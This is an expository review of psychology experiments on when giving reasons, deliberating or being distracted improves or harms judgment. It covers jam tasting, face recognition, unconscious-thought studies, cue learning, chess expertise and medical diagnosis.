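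The other doubt is that most students tasted all five jams before explaining any of them, so they may have confused one with another or relied on whatever was easiest to recall. In an early version of the experiment, five people gave their reasons right after tasting each jam, and they agreed better with the experts. Five people are too few to settle the matter, but if the pattern is real, the harm came from explaining the jams from memory, and explaining a taste while it is fresh may do much less harm.

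The jam tasters did a different kind of analysis from the highway engineers, who judged the beauty of roads best with a written formula. This may explain why the two results seem to conflict. Hammond's group chose the relevant features of each road and supplied their measurements, and a formula then applied the same weights to all 40 roads. The jam tasters had to find the relevant features themselves, and after listing them they still gave an overall rating by feel. They therefore ran the main risk of analysis, picking the wrong cues, without gaining the consistency that is its main benefit.

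### Describing a face

In 1990 Jonathan Schooler and Tonya Engstler-Schooler reported that people who described a face they had seen were worse at recognising it afterwards. They called this verbal overshadowing because they thought the description overshadowed the original memory. Sieck and colleagues list reports of the same effect for colours, shapes, maps, tastes and music. Researchers have since adapted the face task for AI models.

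For the *Registered Replication Report* (2014), many laboratories repeated the experiment under a shared plan fixed in advance. Participants watched a video of a staged bank robbery and later tried to pick the robber out of a line-up. In between, some wrote a description of him, while others listed American states and their capitals. In the original experiment, describing the robber had lowered correct identifications by about 25 percentage points. The laboratories found a drop of 4 points when participants wrote the description straight after the video, and 16 points when they wrote it 20 minutes later, just before the line-up.

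The effect is therefore real, but it is smaller than the first report suggested and depends on timing. The timing fits better with a temporary change of mode, in which people who have just listed features keep comparing features when they should be looking at the whole face. Schooler proposed an explanation of this kind in 2002. The timing fits less well with the description simply replacing the memory, because an early description should then do about as much damage as a late one. Another possibility is that people remember less after 20 minutes, write a worse description and then rely on it.

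Face recognition has a much better standard of correctness than judging jam, because only one person in the line-up committed the robbery. The experiment shows that putting something into words can interfere with a later judgment. It did not test whether an analytic method of identification would be worse than an intuitive one, because participants described the face beforehand rather than identifying it by explicit steps.

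### Why explaining might help on some tasks and hurt on others

Sieck and colleagues propose a mechanism that would produce a crossover. People who have to explain a judgment look for features they can put into words, and doing so makes those features more prominent in the final judgment. Explaining therefore helps when the relevant features are easy to express, but when they are hard to express, people substitute features that are easier to talk about but matter less.

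Business meetings are an everyday example of the second case. Mind Hacks describes how people in meetings spend the most time on trivial matters, such as what colour to paint the bike sheds, because everyone has something to say about them.

For the first case, Sieck and colleagues cite research on the Tower of Hanoi, a puzzle in which people move discs between pegs under fixed rules. The considerations behind a good move are easy to state, and people solve the puzzle better when they must give a reason for each move. Students also learn more from worked examples when they explain the examples to themselves.

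Sieck and colleagues tested the harmful side of this mechanism on analogies between stories. In one story, a hunter shoots at a hawk called Karla and misses because his arrows have no feathers. She gives him some of hers, and he gratefully promises never to shoot at a hawk again. Participants compared stories like this with one of several others, including:

- **A true analogy:** a country survives a badly aimed missile attack, sells its attacker some computers and receives a promise of peace. The plot is the same but the characters are different.
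- **A surface match:** an eagle gives feathers to a sportsman in return for a promise, but he later kills her with a bolt that carries her own feathers. The characters are similar but the plot is different.

After reading a pair of stories, some participants wrote down reasons for the rating they were about to give. Others wrote out the first story from memory, did a crossword or, in the second experiment, went straight to the rating. All participants rated how sound the match was on a scale from 1 to 5. A good judge gives true analogies clearly higher ratings than surface matches.

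The first experiment, with 72 students, found no reliable effect on this ability. In the second, with 128 participants, people rated true analogies higher than surface matches by an average of 1.1 points after a crossword, 0.8 points with no delay, and 0.4 points when they gave reasons. Those who gave reasons rated true analogies about as highly as everyone else did, but rated surface matches too highly. Giving reasons reduced the weight people put on a shared plot, though the evidence for this is modest (p = .03 on a one-sided test).

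The written reasons partly fit the proposed mechanism. In the second experiment, participants compared single events, such as one character attacking another, an average of 2.3 times per story pair, but compared whole plots only about 0.5 times. Four fifths of the plot comparisons were vague, such as saying that the themes were the same. Participants also listed nearly eight similarities for every difference, which may explain why giving reasons raised their ratings overall.

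Differences between individuals fit less well. In the first experiment, people who wrote more about plots were hardly better at telling good analogies from bad ones (a correlation of .09). When they claimed that two stories shared a plot, they were wrong 42% of the time, so writing about the right kind of feature evidently did not guarantee judging it correctly.

These experiments also make it harder to sort tasks into intuitive and analytic ones. In the second experiment, people who gave no reasons followed the criterion for a sound analogy more closely than people who gave reasons. That criterion came from a formal theory, which defines a sound analogy by shared causal relations, so applying it sounds like a task for analysis. If Sieck and colleagues are right, whether the judge can put the relevant features into words matters more than whether an explicit rule for the right answer exists.

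### A crossover within one study

The experiments on jam, faces and stories found that explaining did harm, but their tasks were chosen because it might. McMackin and Slovic (2000), in *When does explicit justification impair decision making?*, included two kinds of task in one laboratory study to find out whether the effect of thinking about reasons depends on the task. Thinking about reasons lowered the objectively measured quality of judgment on a task they classed as intuitive and improved performance on one they classed as analytic.

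This is a crossover, the pattern that Hammond predicted but did not find in his engineers. It is more direct evidence for the matching claim than anything in the highway experiment, where the information and the response scale changed along with the mode. It is also better evidence than a comparison between separate studies, such as the jam study and the Tower of Hanoi research. Those two had opposite results, as the claim predicts, but they differed in their participants, instructions and measures of success as well as in their tasks.

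However, the study used only one task of each kind, so it cannot show which difference between the tasks matters. The highway experiment has the same weakness. Someone designing a router would need to know which difference matters to classify a third task. Ease of expression is one candidate, but testing it would require several tasks that differ in ease of expression and are otherwise alike.

A crossover is also harder to establish than a single effect, because it requires two real effects in opposite directions. Suppose giving reasons improves accuracy by 15 points on one task and makes no difference on another. An experiment will still show some harm on the second task about half the time by chance, and in a small sample the apparent harm can be large. A benefit that differs only in size between tasks would then look like a crossover. A direct replication would help rule this out, but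 nobody appears to have published one.

The general case for intuition is also mixed. Halberstadt and Wilson (2008), in *Reflections on Conscious Reflection*, conclude that people are right to trust their intuitions in at least some circumstances, but add that unwanted or invalid information can contaminate an intuition without the person noticing, as in automatic prejudice. People's impressions may therefore be wrong even on a task that is hard to put into words.

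All these experiments also leave the comparison group free to reason silently, so asking for reasons adds explicit analysis to one group without stopping the other from reasoning. Experiments with distraction try to prevent this silent reasoning.

### Choosing a car after doing a puzzle

The Dutch psychologist Ap Dijksterhuis proposed that people make complicated choices best after not consciously thinking about them for a while. In his theory, conscious thought is precise and can follow rules, but it can handle only a little information at a time. Unconscious thought can handle far more and continues while attention is elsewhere. The theory therefore predicts that deliberation works better for simple choices and distraction works better for complex ones.

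In a typical experiment, participants read 48 statements, one at a time, about four fictional cars. Each car has 12 features, such as good or poor mileage, and the best car is the one with the most desirable features. One group then thinks about the cars for three or four minutes, while another spends the same time on anagrams or a word search. Some experiments add a third group that chooses immediately.

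In an early study in *Science*, 60% of the distracted participants chose the best car, compared with 25% of those who had deliberated. There were four cars, so random guessing would also have achieved 25%. *On making the right choice* (Nieuwenstein, Wierenga and colleagues, 2015) lists 20 people in each group, so the percentages represent 12 and 5 people respectively.

The task is an odd test of analysis because participants usually cannot look at the statements again or make notes, so they have to deliberate from memory and cannot check their steps. Newell's group let some deliberators keep the information. Acker (2008) judged, in *New findings on unconscious versus conscious thought in decision making*, that including these participants would have made little difference to the overall results.

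The criterion is also artificial, because counting features can give a car's cupholders the same weight as its fuel economy. Newell and Shanks report that when researchers asked participants how much each feature mattered to them, most participants in every group had chosen the car that their own answers favoured. Some apparent errors may therefore have occurred because participants weighted the features differently from the experimenter.

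Acker repeated the car experiment with Australian students and got the opposite result. On a ten-point scale, students who had deliberated rated the best car 2.6 points above the worst. The gap was 2.0 points for those who answered immediately and 1.2 for those who had been distracted with a word search. The distracted students preferred the second-best car to the best one. Each group had about 30 students, so this result was not conclusive either.

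Acker then pooled 17 experiments with 888 participants. Here and in the later analyses, the effect is the difference between the groups in standard deviations, and positive numbers favour distraction. By convention, .2 is small and .8 is large. Acker's average was .251, but its uncertainty range included zero. Only five experiments had statistically significant results. All five favoured distraction, and they had the largest effects and the smallest samples.

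Madelijn Strick, Dijksterhuis and colleagues published a more favourable analysis in 2011, with an average effect of .218. The effect was larger when the choice was complex, when participants formed an overall impression, and when pictures accompanied the statements. It was also larger when the statements were grouped by option, appeared only briefly, and were followed by a short word search. On this view, other researchers failed to find the effect because they had not created these conditions.

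| Analysis | Average effect | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Acker, 17 experiments | .251 | −.02 to .52 |
| Strick and colleagues, published and unpublished data | .218 | .13 to .31 |
| Nieuwenstein and colleagues, 61 results | .15 | .03 to .26 |
| The same 61 results, corrected for missing studies | .018 | −.10 to .14 |

### Why small studies gave large effects

Nieuwenstein and colleagues suspected that the effect did not exist and that the method produced false positives. Each participant makes just one choice, which is either right or wrong. A single choice is a poor measure of how well someone chooses in general, because it also depends on memory, concentration, interest in cars and luck. The experiments usually compare different people, so random assignment has to balance these differences between the groups, which it does reliably only when the groups are large.

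If distraction has no effect and 45% of people choose the best car either way, the difference between two groups of 20 people has a standard error of 16 percentage points. The difference must reach about 31 points to be statistically significant, so any significant result from a study of this size will look large, even if the true effect is tiny or zero. With 200 people in each group, the standard error falls to 5 points.

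Selective publication makes this worse. Nieuwenstein and colleagues suggest that journals found a benefit of distraction more newsworthy than a benefit of thinking, and could reject studies with the opposite result because their samples were small. The literature Acker reviewed fits this account. Apart from his own experiment, all the published data supported the theory, and the contrary results were in manuscripts not yet published.

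Such experiments can easily mislead, as their findings about gender show. Dijksterhuis reported in 2004 that men chose particularly well after distraction. *The unconscious thought advantage* (Nieuwenstein and van Rijn, 2012) found instead that men did significantly better after deliberation, in four experiments with 24 to 48 participants each. To check this, Nieuwenstein and colleagues tested 399 people and found that gender did not change the effect of either condition.

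Nieuwenstein and van Rijn also tallied the results of 55 published experiments. Distraction was better in 25, deliberation was better in 4, and 26 found no significant difference. In all but one of the studies that found an advantage for distraction, the people who deliberated did no better than chance. The advantage therefore appeared mainly where deliberators had done unusually badly, as we would expect if random variation between small groups produced many of the positive results.

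### The test with 399 participants

Nieuwenstein and colleagues designed their large experiment to meet all the conditions that Strick's group had identified. Students at the University of Amsterdam formed impressions of four options with 12 features each. They saw each feature with a picture for 2.5 seconds, and the features were grouped by option. Every student made one choice after deliberating and another after being distracted by a three-minute word search, with cars as the options in one choice and apartments in the other. Because each student did both, the comparison did not depend on having two similar groups.

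The students chose the best option 58.2% of the time after deliberation and 61.9% after distraction, a difference that was not statistically significant (p = .30). On their first choices alone, the figures were 55.6% and 55.2%, so the small lead for distraction came entirely from second choices.

Across six earlier experiments by proponents of the theory, 31% of choices were correct after deliberation and 62% after distraction. Nieuwenstein and colleagues calculated that their own data were almost eight times as probable if distraction had no effect as if it had the kind of effect those six experiments suggested. This is good evidence against a large advantage, but weaker evidence against a small one. The uncertainty around the overall difference runs from roughly 3 percentage points in favour of deliberation to 11 in favour of distraction. Strick's average effect across all conditions, .218,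 would be about 9 points, which is inside that range, but conditions chosen to maximise the effect should have produced a larger one.

The meta-analysis led to a similar conclusion. Its 61 results averaged .15, but significant advantages for distraction appeared only in the less precise studies. Nieuwenstein and colleagues corrected for this with a method that assumes small studies should scatter evenly around the true effect and fills in those that seem to be missing. Adding ten results this way reduced the average to .018. The assumption can be wrong, for instance if small studies use better conditions, but the large experiment had tested that possibility directly.

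Finding no difference does not show that the two modes are equally good. Students who could stop deliberating whenever they liked took only 23 seconds on average, and those who took longer were no more accurate. Nieuwenstein and colleagues suggest that people had already made up their minds while reading. The distracted students then recalled their opinion, and the others looked for reasons to keep theirs. If so, the method did not compare analytic with intuitive judgment, and its results are weak evidence for or against matching the mode to the task.

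### Distraction and medical diagnosis

Medical cases provide a better standard for accuracy than a count of car features, because researchers can often compare a diagnosis with what the patient turned out to have. In 2010 De Vries and colleagues reported that clinical psychology students diagnosed two complex cases more accurately after a word puzzle than after four minutes' thought. Some researchers later recommended unconscious thought to doctors.

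Vadillo, Kostopoulou and Shanks (2015), in *A critical review and meta-analysis of the unconscious thought effect*, pooled that study with the three others they could find. In one, doctors and students diagnosed simple and complex cases under several conditions, with inconsistent results. In another, doctors and students estimated patients' life expectancy, and distraction made no significant difference. In the most recent, family doctors diagnosed three difficult cases and did about equally well whether they answered at once, after a distraction or after as much thought as they wanted.

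Across 17 comparisons, distraction had no significant overall effect, and the complexity of the case made no reliable difference, contrary to Dijksterhuis's theory. Vadillo and colleagues found no sign of missing studies. Distraction appeared to make experts slightly worse (an effect of −.14) and novices slightly better (.24). These two effects differed significantly from each other, although neither differed reliably from zero.

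This pattern resembles a crossover between kinds of people rather than kinds of task, and it is too uncertain to act on. It also contradicts an earlier suggestion by Dijksterhuis's group that unconscious thought helps experts most. One of the four studies found a result in the same direction as the pooled result. Nieuwenstein and van Rijn note that doctors in that study diagnosed complex cases better after deliberating than after a distraction, while students did equally well in both conditions.

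### Which findings have held up

Verbal overshadowing has the strongest support. Many laboratories found it under a plan fixed in advance, although the effect shrank from 25 points to 16 in more favourable conditions and to 4 in less favourable ones. The jam result still stands, but it depends on a small sample and on treating expert opinion as the right answer. The evidence that giving reasons distracts people from the deeper similarities between stories is weaker, because only one of two experiments found a reliable effect.

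McMackin and Slovic's crossover also holds up. It is the most direct support for the matching claim in these experiments, but it needs replication with more tasks. The claim that distraction improves complex choices has not held up. If distraction has any advantage, it is a few points at most, and the research shows no reliable way to produce it.

An experiment by the psychologist Nalini Ambady suggests why the two lines of research reached different results. People rated others immediately, after a delay, after a distraction or after giving reasons. Those who gave reasons were much less accurate, while the other three groups were about equally accurate. For the matching claim, this means that the kind of explanation a task demands matters more than how much thought people give it.

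## Learning experiments in which the right rule is known

Psychologists who use jams or faces can only guess at the structure of their tasks, because nobody can write down the formula that makes one strawberry jam better than another. In a learning experiment, the psychologist invents the task, including the rule that links the cues to the right answer. Participants see a series of made-up objects, estimate a number for each one and then learn the correct number. The criterion is exact, and the psychologist can change the rule while keeping the same pictures, which in Hammond's terms changes the task's depth but not its surface.

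However, the participants do not know the rule. Anyone who had the formula and a calculator would get every answer right by analysis, whatever the structure of the task. These experiments therefore test which mode suits a judge who must learn from examples how the cues relate to the answer.

### Weighing cues and comparing cases

In *Contingencies*, De Langhe describes two experts who predict that a new phone will sell moderately well. The first reasons that the long battery life will help sales and the awkward software will hurt them. The second remembers a similar phone that came out a few months earlier and sold moderately well. The first expert follows a rule, giving each cue a weight and adding up the effects. The second compares the new case with remembered ones, giving the most weight to the most similar.

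The psychologists Peter Juslin, Linnea Karlsson and Henrik Olsson proposed that people use rules when the effects of the cues add together, and fall back on remembered cases when they do not. Differences between individuals suggest that these are two separate strategies. Hoffmann (2014), in *Pillars of judgment*, found that working memory better predicted performance on tasks that suit rules, while memory for particular past events was more closely linked to performance on tasks that suit remembered cases.

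Hoffmann, von Helversen and Rieskamp (2013), in *Deliberation's Blindsight*, used one task of each kind. Participants estimated how many small creatures a comic figure could catch, judging by features such as its hair, nose and ears. In the additive task, the answer was

creatures = 10 + 4x₁ + 3x₂ + 2x₃ + x₄

where each x is 1 if the figure has the helpful version of that feature and 0 if it does not. Suppose a learner has seen a figure with no helpful features, which catches 10 creatures, and four figures with one helpful feature each, which catch 14, 13, 12 and 11. Subtraction gives the weight of each feature, so the learner can correctly predict that a figure with all four will catch 20.

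Estimating from remembered cases works badly here. The usual model weights each case by e^(−h × d), where d is the number of features on which it differs from the new figure and h is how sharply the person tells cases apart. The estimate is the weighted average of the remembered answers, so it can't exceed the largest of them, 14. With h = 2, the estimate is 12.4.

The other task had five features, and the answer, rounded to a whole number, was

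creatures = 0.2 × e^((22x₁ + 20x₂ + 17x₃ + 15x₄ + 12x₅)/15)

Each helpful feature now multiplies the catch, and the third roughly triples it. Adding the third feature raises the catch from 0 to 1 in a figure with no other helpful features and from 20 to 62 in a figure with all the others, so no single weight can fit both increases. The additive rule that best fits the 16 training figures gives the third feature a weight of 18 and predicts that a figure with no helpful features will catch −12 creatures. For a new figure with only the first and third features, it predicts 15, but the right answer is 3. Comparing the new figure with the training figures, again with h = 2, gives 3.4, because the closest training figure catches 1 and gets almost two thirds of the weight.

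This crossover is between adding up cues and comparing cases, which is narrower than one between analysis and intuition. A learner who noticed that the features multiply could write down the right rule and do well on both tasks. The prediction depends on people finding it hard to discover any rule more complicated than a sum.

Comparing cases is also not always intuitive. The second phone expert, for example, can name the earlier phone and explain the resemblance. Few people could explain a judgment based on a weighted average of 16 comic figures, so comparing cases is a reasonable stand-in for intuition in these experiments.

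People do not always switch strategies when the task changes. *Unpacking cognitive processes in additive and non-additive multiple-cue tasks* reports that people switched as expected when the cues were numbers but did not switch systematically when the cues were words. Hoffmann also notes that people may return to an unsuitable additive rule if comparing cases does not work quickly.

### Learning with a mind on something else

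Finding a rule uses working memory, because the learner has to keep a guess in mind while testing it. Hoffmann and colleagues reasoned that comparing cases uses less. If so, occupying people's working memory should make them rely more on remembered cases and do better at the multiplicative task.

Ninety people learned this task from 16 figures. One group had nothing else to do, another had to remember two letters during each trial, and a third had to remember four. Everyone then judged the 16 familiar figures and 16 new ones, with no letters to remember and no feedback. Hoffmann and colleagues checked whether each person's answers best fitted an additive rule, remembered cases, or a baseline model that gives every figure the same answer. The errors below are root-mean-square errors, measured in creatures.

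| Load while learning | Error, familiar figures | Error, new figures | Additive rule | Remembered cases | Same answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 8.03 | 12.87 | 43% | 43% | 13% |
| Two letters | 8.79 | 10.55 | 17% | 66% | 17% |
| Four letters | 10.49 | 9.30 | 7% | 60% | 33% |

People who had learned under load judged the new figures more accurately (p = .022), and far fewer of them followed an additive rule. They judged the familiar figures less accurately, but this difference was not statistically significant. Across all 32 figures, the three groups had similar errors (11.2, 10.2 and 10.3). Load therefore helped people generalise to new cases but did not clearly improve their accuracy overall.

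The errors on new figures were also large. Someone who always answered 9, roughly the average for the training figures, would have had an error of about 8, lower than any group's. The same-answer model was the best fit for a third of the people in the four-letter group, so part of the benefit may have come from people who had stopped telling the figures apart. This cannot be the whole explanation, because load still improved judgment among the 70 people for whom one of the other two models fitted best.

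Sixty other people learned the additive task, half of them while remembering four letters. Their average error was 2.32 with the letters and 2.15 without, a difference well within what chance could produce. The memory load thus helped on one structure and made no detectable difference on the other, so these results do not show a crossover.

Hoffmann and colleagues do find a crossover when they compare people by strategy. Those who relied more on remembered cases judged new figures better in the multiplicative task and worse in the additive one. But people chose their own strategies, and those who kept using a poor rule in the multiplicative task may have been weaker learners in other ways.

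Related findings are in dispute. In 2010 Filoteo, Lauritzen and Maddox reported that a distracting task helped people learn categories that have no easily stated rule. Ben Newell and colleagues challenged this in 2013, finding that people learned such categories better when they had more time to think. The kind of distraction may also matter, since Hoffmann and colleagues cite evidence that visual load, unlike the verbal load of remembering letters, makes it harder to learn categories by similarity.

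### Having to justify a judgment

If load makes people use rules less, having to justify their judgments might make them use rules more. De Langhe, Van Osselaer and Wierenga (2011) tested this in three experiments, reported in *The effects of process and outcome accountability on judgment process and performance*. Participants learned to use cues such as colour and shape to predict the popularity of phones for elderly people. Some expected to justify how they made their predictions and knew they would be judged only on the quality of their argument (process accountability), while others knew they would be judged only on their accuracy (outcome accountability).

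When the effects of the cues added up, the people who expected to justify their method predicted more accurately, even though the others had more reason to care about accuracy. When the cues related to popularity in a more complicated way, the two groups did about equally well. De Langhe and colleagues conclude that process accountability improves the use of rules but does not affect the use of remembered cases. They also found that the effects depended on people's analytical intelligence and how much they favoured a rational style of thinking.

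Sluga, in *Hour of Judgment*, repeated the additive version with people from the same participant pool, after de Langhe had reviewed the materials. The people who expected to justify their method again did better, but the effect was about half the original size and its 95% interval included zero. Sluga did not repeat the more complicated version, so the replication tests the benefit for additive tasks but not whether that benefit depends on the task's structure.

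In *Justifying the judgment process affects neither judgment accuracy, nor strategy use*, Hoffmann, Gaissmaier and von Helversen (2017) expected justification to improve judgment on an additive task but harm it on a multiplicative one by drawing people away from remembered cases. In both tasks, participants estimated how poisonous a bug was from its legs, antennae, wings and spots. One group had to explain 20 of their 250 training judgments well enough for another person to reproduce them.

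Neither half of the crossover appeared. On the multiplicative task (144 participants), the average error in the final test was 6.2 for those who had justified their judgments and 5.5 for the control group. The data were about five and a half times as likely if the groups did not differ as if they did. On the additive task (110 participants), the average errors were 6.2 with justification and 5.8 without, which is strong evidence against an improvement. Justification did not change people's strategies. It only made them slightly less confident immediately afterwards.

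The multiplicative experiment included a third group, who broke some of their judgments down into the contribution of each cue. This is close to a direct instruction to analyse, yet the model of remembered cases was the best fit for 64% of this group, compared with 56% of the control group.

The 2011 and 2017 results may be compatible, because the studies used different comparison groups. De Langhe and colleagues compared people who had to justify their method with people who were accountable for their accuracy, whereas Hoffmann and colleagues used a control group with no accountability instructions. Hoffmann and colleagues suggest that accountability for outcomes makes judgment worse, which would make justification look helpful by comparison. However, De Langhe and colleagues cite earlier research in which people who had to justify their method did better on additive tasks than a control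 group. Hoffmann and colleagues also paid everyone for accuracy, so even their control group had a stake in the outcome.

The demand for justification may also have been too weak in the 2017 study. Participants were asked to justify their judgments in only 8% of training trials, and they gave reasons in only 70% of their justifications in the multiplicative task and 56% in the additive task. Justification could therefore still have a small benefit on additive tasks. Even if the 2011 result is right, it shows only that the benefit varies with the structure of the task, not that justification does harm on any structure.

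Research on category learning provides some evidence of harm. Hoffmann and colleagues describe an experiment by DeCaro's group in which filming people made them worse at learning categories that required integrating several features, but did not affect how well they learned categories with a simple rule.

### Looking for rules in strings of letters

The psychologist Arthur Reber used artificial grammars to study learning. Such a grammar works like a map of one-way streets, where each street adds a letter and every complete route spells a legal string. People study some legal strings and then sort new strings into legal and illegal. They usually do better than chance, although they can state few of the rules.

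In an experiment published in 1976, Reber told some participants that the strings followed rules and encouraged them to look for those rules, while others simply memorised the strings. Those who looked for rules sorted the new strings less accurately. In 1980, Reber and three colleagues reported that looking for rules did harm when the strings appeared in a haphazard order but helped when the layout made their structure easy to see. The grammar was the same in both cases, so the difference came from how the strings were presented. This suggests that telling people to analyse helps when they have a realistic chance of finding the right rule, and otherwise leads them to invent wrong ones.

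The harm from looking for rules has not replicated reliably. Dienes, Broadbent and Berry found in 1991 that telling people to look for rules made no difference to how well they sorted strings. They also found that people's judgments about isolated parts of strings were enough to account for their performance. Someone who recognises common pairs of letters can do well without any intuitive grasp of the whole grammar.

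Marte Fallshore and Jonathan Schooler combined this task with verbal overshadowing in 1993. They reported that having people put what they had learned into words impaired their performance on a later transfer test. This extends the finding about faces to material with an exact rule, but the evidence is a single conference paper.

### Explaining categories that have exceptions

*The Hazards of Explanation* (2013), by Joseph Williams, Tania Lombrozo and Bob Rehder, reports two experiments, one with man-made objects and one with people, in which participants learned to sort examples into categories. Explaining why examples belonged to their categories slowed learning when the obvious pattern had exceptions. A new waiter faces a similar task when the morning regulars take their coffee black, except for two he has to remember.

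Williams and colleagues argue that explaining makes people look for broad patterns. This usually helps, because a pattern that holds throughout saves the learner from memorising each case. But when a pattern has exceptions, people who are explaining tend to keep applying it to cases it does not fit. This account can be used to predict when explaining will do harm. It also differs from the one Sieck and colleagues gave for analogies, because here the misleading pattern and the exceptions are both easy to put into words.

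The harm was to learning, however. Someone who has already learned the exceptions might be able to explain a judgment without getting it wrong, but the experiments did not test this. In the load and justification experiments, too, people had letters to remember or reasons to give only while they were learning, not when they were tested. These experiments are therefore better evidence about how to learn a task than about how to judge a case afterwards. This distinction also matters for the versions of the grammar and exceptions tasks that researchers have since given to language models.

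## Studies of experts and of people who check AI output

The participants in the learning experiments were new to their tasks. Experienced nurses and chess players have had years to learn which cues matter, so skilled work is a good place to look for cases where intuition outperforms analysis, if there are any. Most studies of experts find that analysis helps on hard cases and makes little difference on easy ones, so the size of its advantage varies with difficulty. One pair of experiments comes closer to a crossover, where analysis is better for some tasks and intuition for others.

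### When an expert's intuition deserves trust

The psychologists Daniel Kahneman and Gary Klein had opposite experiences with intuitive judgment. Klein had studied commanders of firefighting crews, who usually thought of a single plan, imagined carrying it out and acted on it if it seemed to work. Kahneman had assessed candidates for officer training in the Israeli army. He felt sure he understood each one, but training school results showed that his assessments predicted almost nothing. In *Conditions for Intuitive Expertise*, Kahneman and Klein (2009) tried to work out which professionals' intuitions deserve trust, and agreed on two conditions for trusting them.

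The first is a regular environment, in which the available cues are reliably related to the right answer. A burning building usually shows signs before it collapses, whereas public information is almost useless for predicting a share price because the price already reflects it. A regular environment can still involve luck. Poker is regular because skilled players find good bets more often, even though they lose some of them.

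The second condition is that the judge has had enough practice to learn the cues, with quick, clear feedback. When two people face the same case, only one of them may have an intuition worth trusting. Hammond's list of task properties largely leaves out this difference in the judges' histories.

A judge's experience can also differ from one part of a job to another. Kahneman and Klein give the example of auditors, who may be expert at checking accounts receivable but much worse at spotting signs of fraud. People can even learn the wrong lesson from feedback. Kahneman and Klein retell the story of an early twentieth-century physician who often had a hunch that a patient was about to develop typhoid. He checked by feeling the patient's tongue but did not wash his hands between patients, so he spread the disease and his hunches came true.

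People cannot easily tell by introspection whether they meet the two conditions. Their confidence often depends on how well the information fits together, even when the information is poor. This rules out the simplest way of choosing a mode, which is to trust an impression whenever it feels certain.

Intuition that meets the conditions is likely to be good, but not necessarily better than analysis. In one of the same article's examples, nurses in a neonatal intensive care unit could detect dangerous infections before blood tests came back positive, but at first they could not explain how. Researchers questioned them about particular incidents and identified the cues, some of which were missing from the medical literature. A few were the opposite of the signs of infection in adults. The researchers then built a training programme around the cues. The nurses' intuition had been better than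 any analysis based on what could be looked up, but part of that advantage could be written down and taught.

### Basketball shots and designer handbags

Dane, Rockmann and Pratt (2012), in *When should I trust my gut?*, tested how expertise changes the value of intuition. They used two tasks that are hard to break down into steps, one involving basketball and the other telling genuine designer handbags from fakes. In both experiments, intuition was more effective relative to analysis among people with high expertise than among those with low expertise.

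This fits the second of Kahneman and Klein's conditions, because the task stayed the same and the judges' experience made the difference. The task also has a firm criterion, since each handbag is either genuine or fake. However, the finding does not by itself establish a crossover, because intuition can gain on analysis as expertise grows without ever overtaking it. Any crossover here would also be between kinds of judge, so a router would need information about the judge as well as the task.

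Experienced people do not always do better with intuition, either. In two experiments on everyday college problems, experienced undergraduates did better with analysis, while newcomers did better with a holistic approach.

### Chess players with and without time to think

Chess has precise ratings of skill, and computer programs can score every move. *Intuition and deliberation in elite expertise* (Vidulich and Tsang, 2026) describes an experiment that used both, published by Moxley and colleagues in 2012. Players thought aloud for five minutes about each position and then chose a move. The stronger group had an average rating of 2194 and the weaker group 1836, on a scale where beginners fall below 1000 and grandmasters are above 2500. The researchers used a chess program to compare the first move each player mentioned with the one they finally chose.

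Both groups' final moves were better than their first ideas, especially in difficult positions. In easy positions, the stronger players kept their first idea 73% of the time and the weaker players 50%. In difficult ones, the figures fell to 22% and 25%. The stronger players' first ideas were therefore often good enough in easy positions, but deliberation still helped them in difficult ones.

In *Intuition in chess*, Chassy, Lahaye and colleagues (2023) object that the first move a player mentions is a poor measure of intuition, because players in similar experiments spent two or three minutes studying the position before they proposed anything. The objection is reasonable, but it does not obviously help the case for intuition. If the first moves already included some analysis, the experiment may have understated how much analysis adds to a real first impression.

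In their own experiment, Chassy and colleagues gave 63 chess players, from candidate masters to members of the world elite, five seconds to look at each position. The players then judged which side was ahead, and by how much, on a seven-point scale. Skill accounted for 44% of the variation in their errors. Strong players evidently have much better intuitions than weaker ones, but the experiment cannot show whether intuition or analysis is more accurate, because nobody had time to analyse.

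Extra time may help the strongest chess players less. *When do expert decision makers trust their intuition?* (2022) compared fast choices with considered ones and found that players just below master level gained from more time, while masters did not. Vidulich and Tsang's results suggest otherwise. They studied 20 grandmasters who had played the same opponents at two speeds, averaging about three minutes a move in one tournament and 7.5 seconds in the other. A program counted any move worse than the best available one as a blunder. Blunders rose from 20% of moves in the slower games to 27% in the fast ones, and the average blunder went from about as bad as losing one pawn to nearly as bad as losing a pawn and a half. Eighteen of the 20 players did worse overall in the fast games.

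Chess programs find good moves by searching through possible continuations, so the criterion could favour players who do the same. But the scores also matched the results of the games. In the slower tournament, losers gave away 0.39 of a pawn per move and winners 0.15.

Vidulich and Tsang also examined 11 world championship matches among seven champions, in which the players chose how long to spend on each move. Moves made in under a minute were better on average than slower ones, except just before move 40, when the players faced a deadline. The champions seem to have recognised which positions they could safely play fast, although they may have worked out some of these moves during their opponents' turns.

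Like a router, the champions chose a mode for each case, and on average they chose well. Their fast moves included the fewest blunders, but those blunders were the largest. When a champion wrongly decided that a position needed no thought, the mistake could lose the game. They had also spent decades in an environment where errors have quick, visible consequences, which probably helped them learn when to stop and think.

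### Reflection in medical diagnosis

In an experiment reported in *Effects of reflective practice on the accuracy of medical diagnoses*, Mamede, Schmidt and Penaforte (2008) asked 42 hospital residents in Brazil to diagnose 16 written cases, some simple and some complex. Each resident diagnosed some cases by recognising a pattern and others by structured reflection. Reflection improved accuracy on the complex cases and made no difference on the simple ones. The interaction between diagnostic method and case complexity was only just statistically significant (p < .05).

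This is an interaction without a crossover, so letting residents diagnose routine cases at a glance would save time but not improve accuracy. It would also risk missing a rare disease that looks routine.

Later studies conflict, partly because they use the word "reflection" for different procedures. Mamede and Schmidt (2017), in *Reflection in Medical Diagnosis*, reviewed 31 empirical papers and sorted them by when the reflection took place. In four, participants had to list the relevant features of a case before suggesting any diagnosis. This did not make them more accurate than diagnosing by resemblance to earlier cases. In two of these studies, on reading heart traces, some students made a quick diagnosis and then checked it against the list of features. These students did better than those who used only resemblance and those who listed features first.

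One explanation is that people who list features without a diagnosis in mind collect too many that suggest the wrong one. The students who listed features first did report more signs of incorrect diagnoses. Wilson and Schooler's jam tasters may have had a similar problem, since they also had to list features with nothing to guide them. People who use analysis to check an impression have something specific to look for. Mamede and Schmidt found that this kind of reflection helped most when instructions made doctors check their first diagnosis against the evidence in the case.

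*Effects of deliberate reflection on diagnostic accuracy, confidence and diagnostic calibration* reports that students who reflected on dermatology cases were substantially more accurate than students who did not. Reflection did not make their confidence match their accuracy any better. The accuracy result does not show the crossover one might expect for skin diseases, which doctors diagnose largely by eye.

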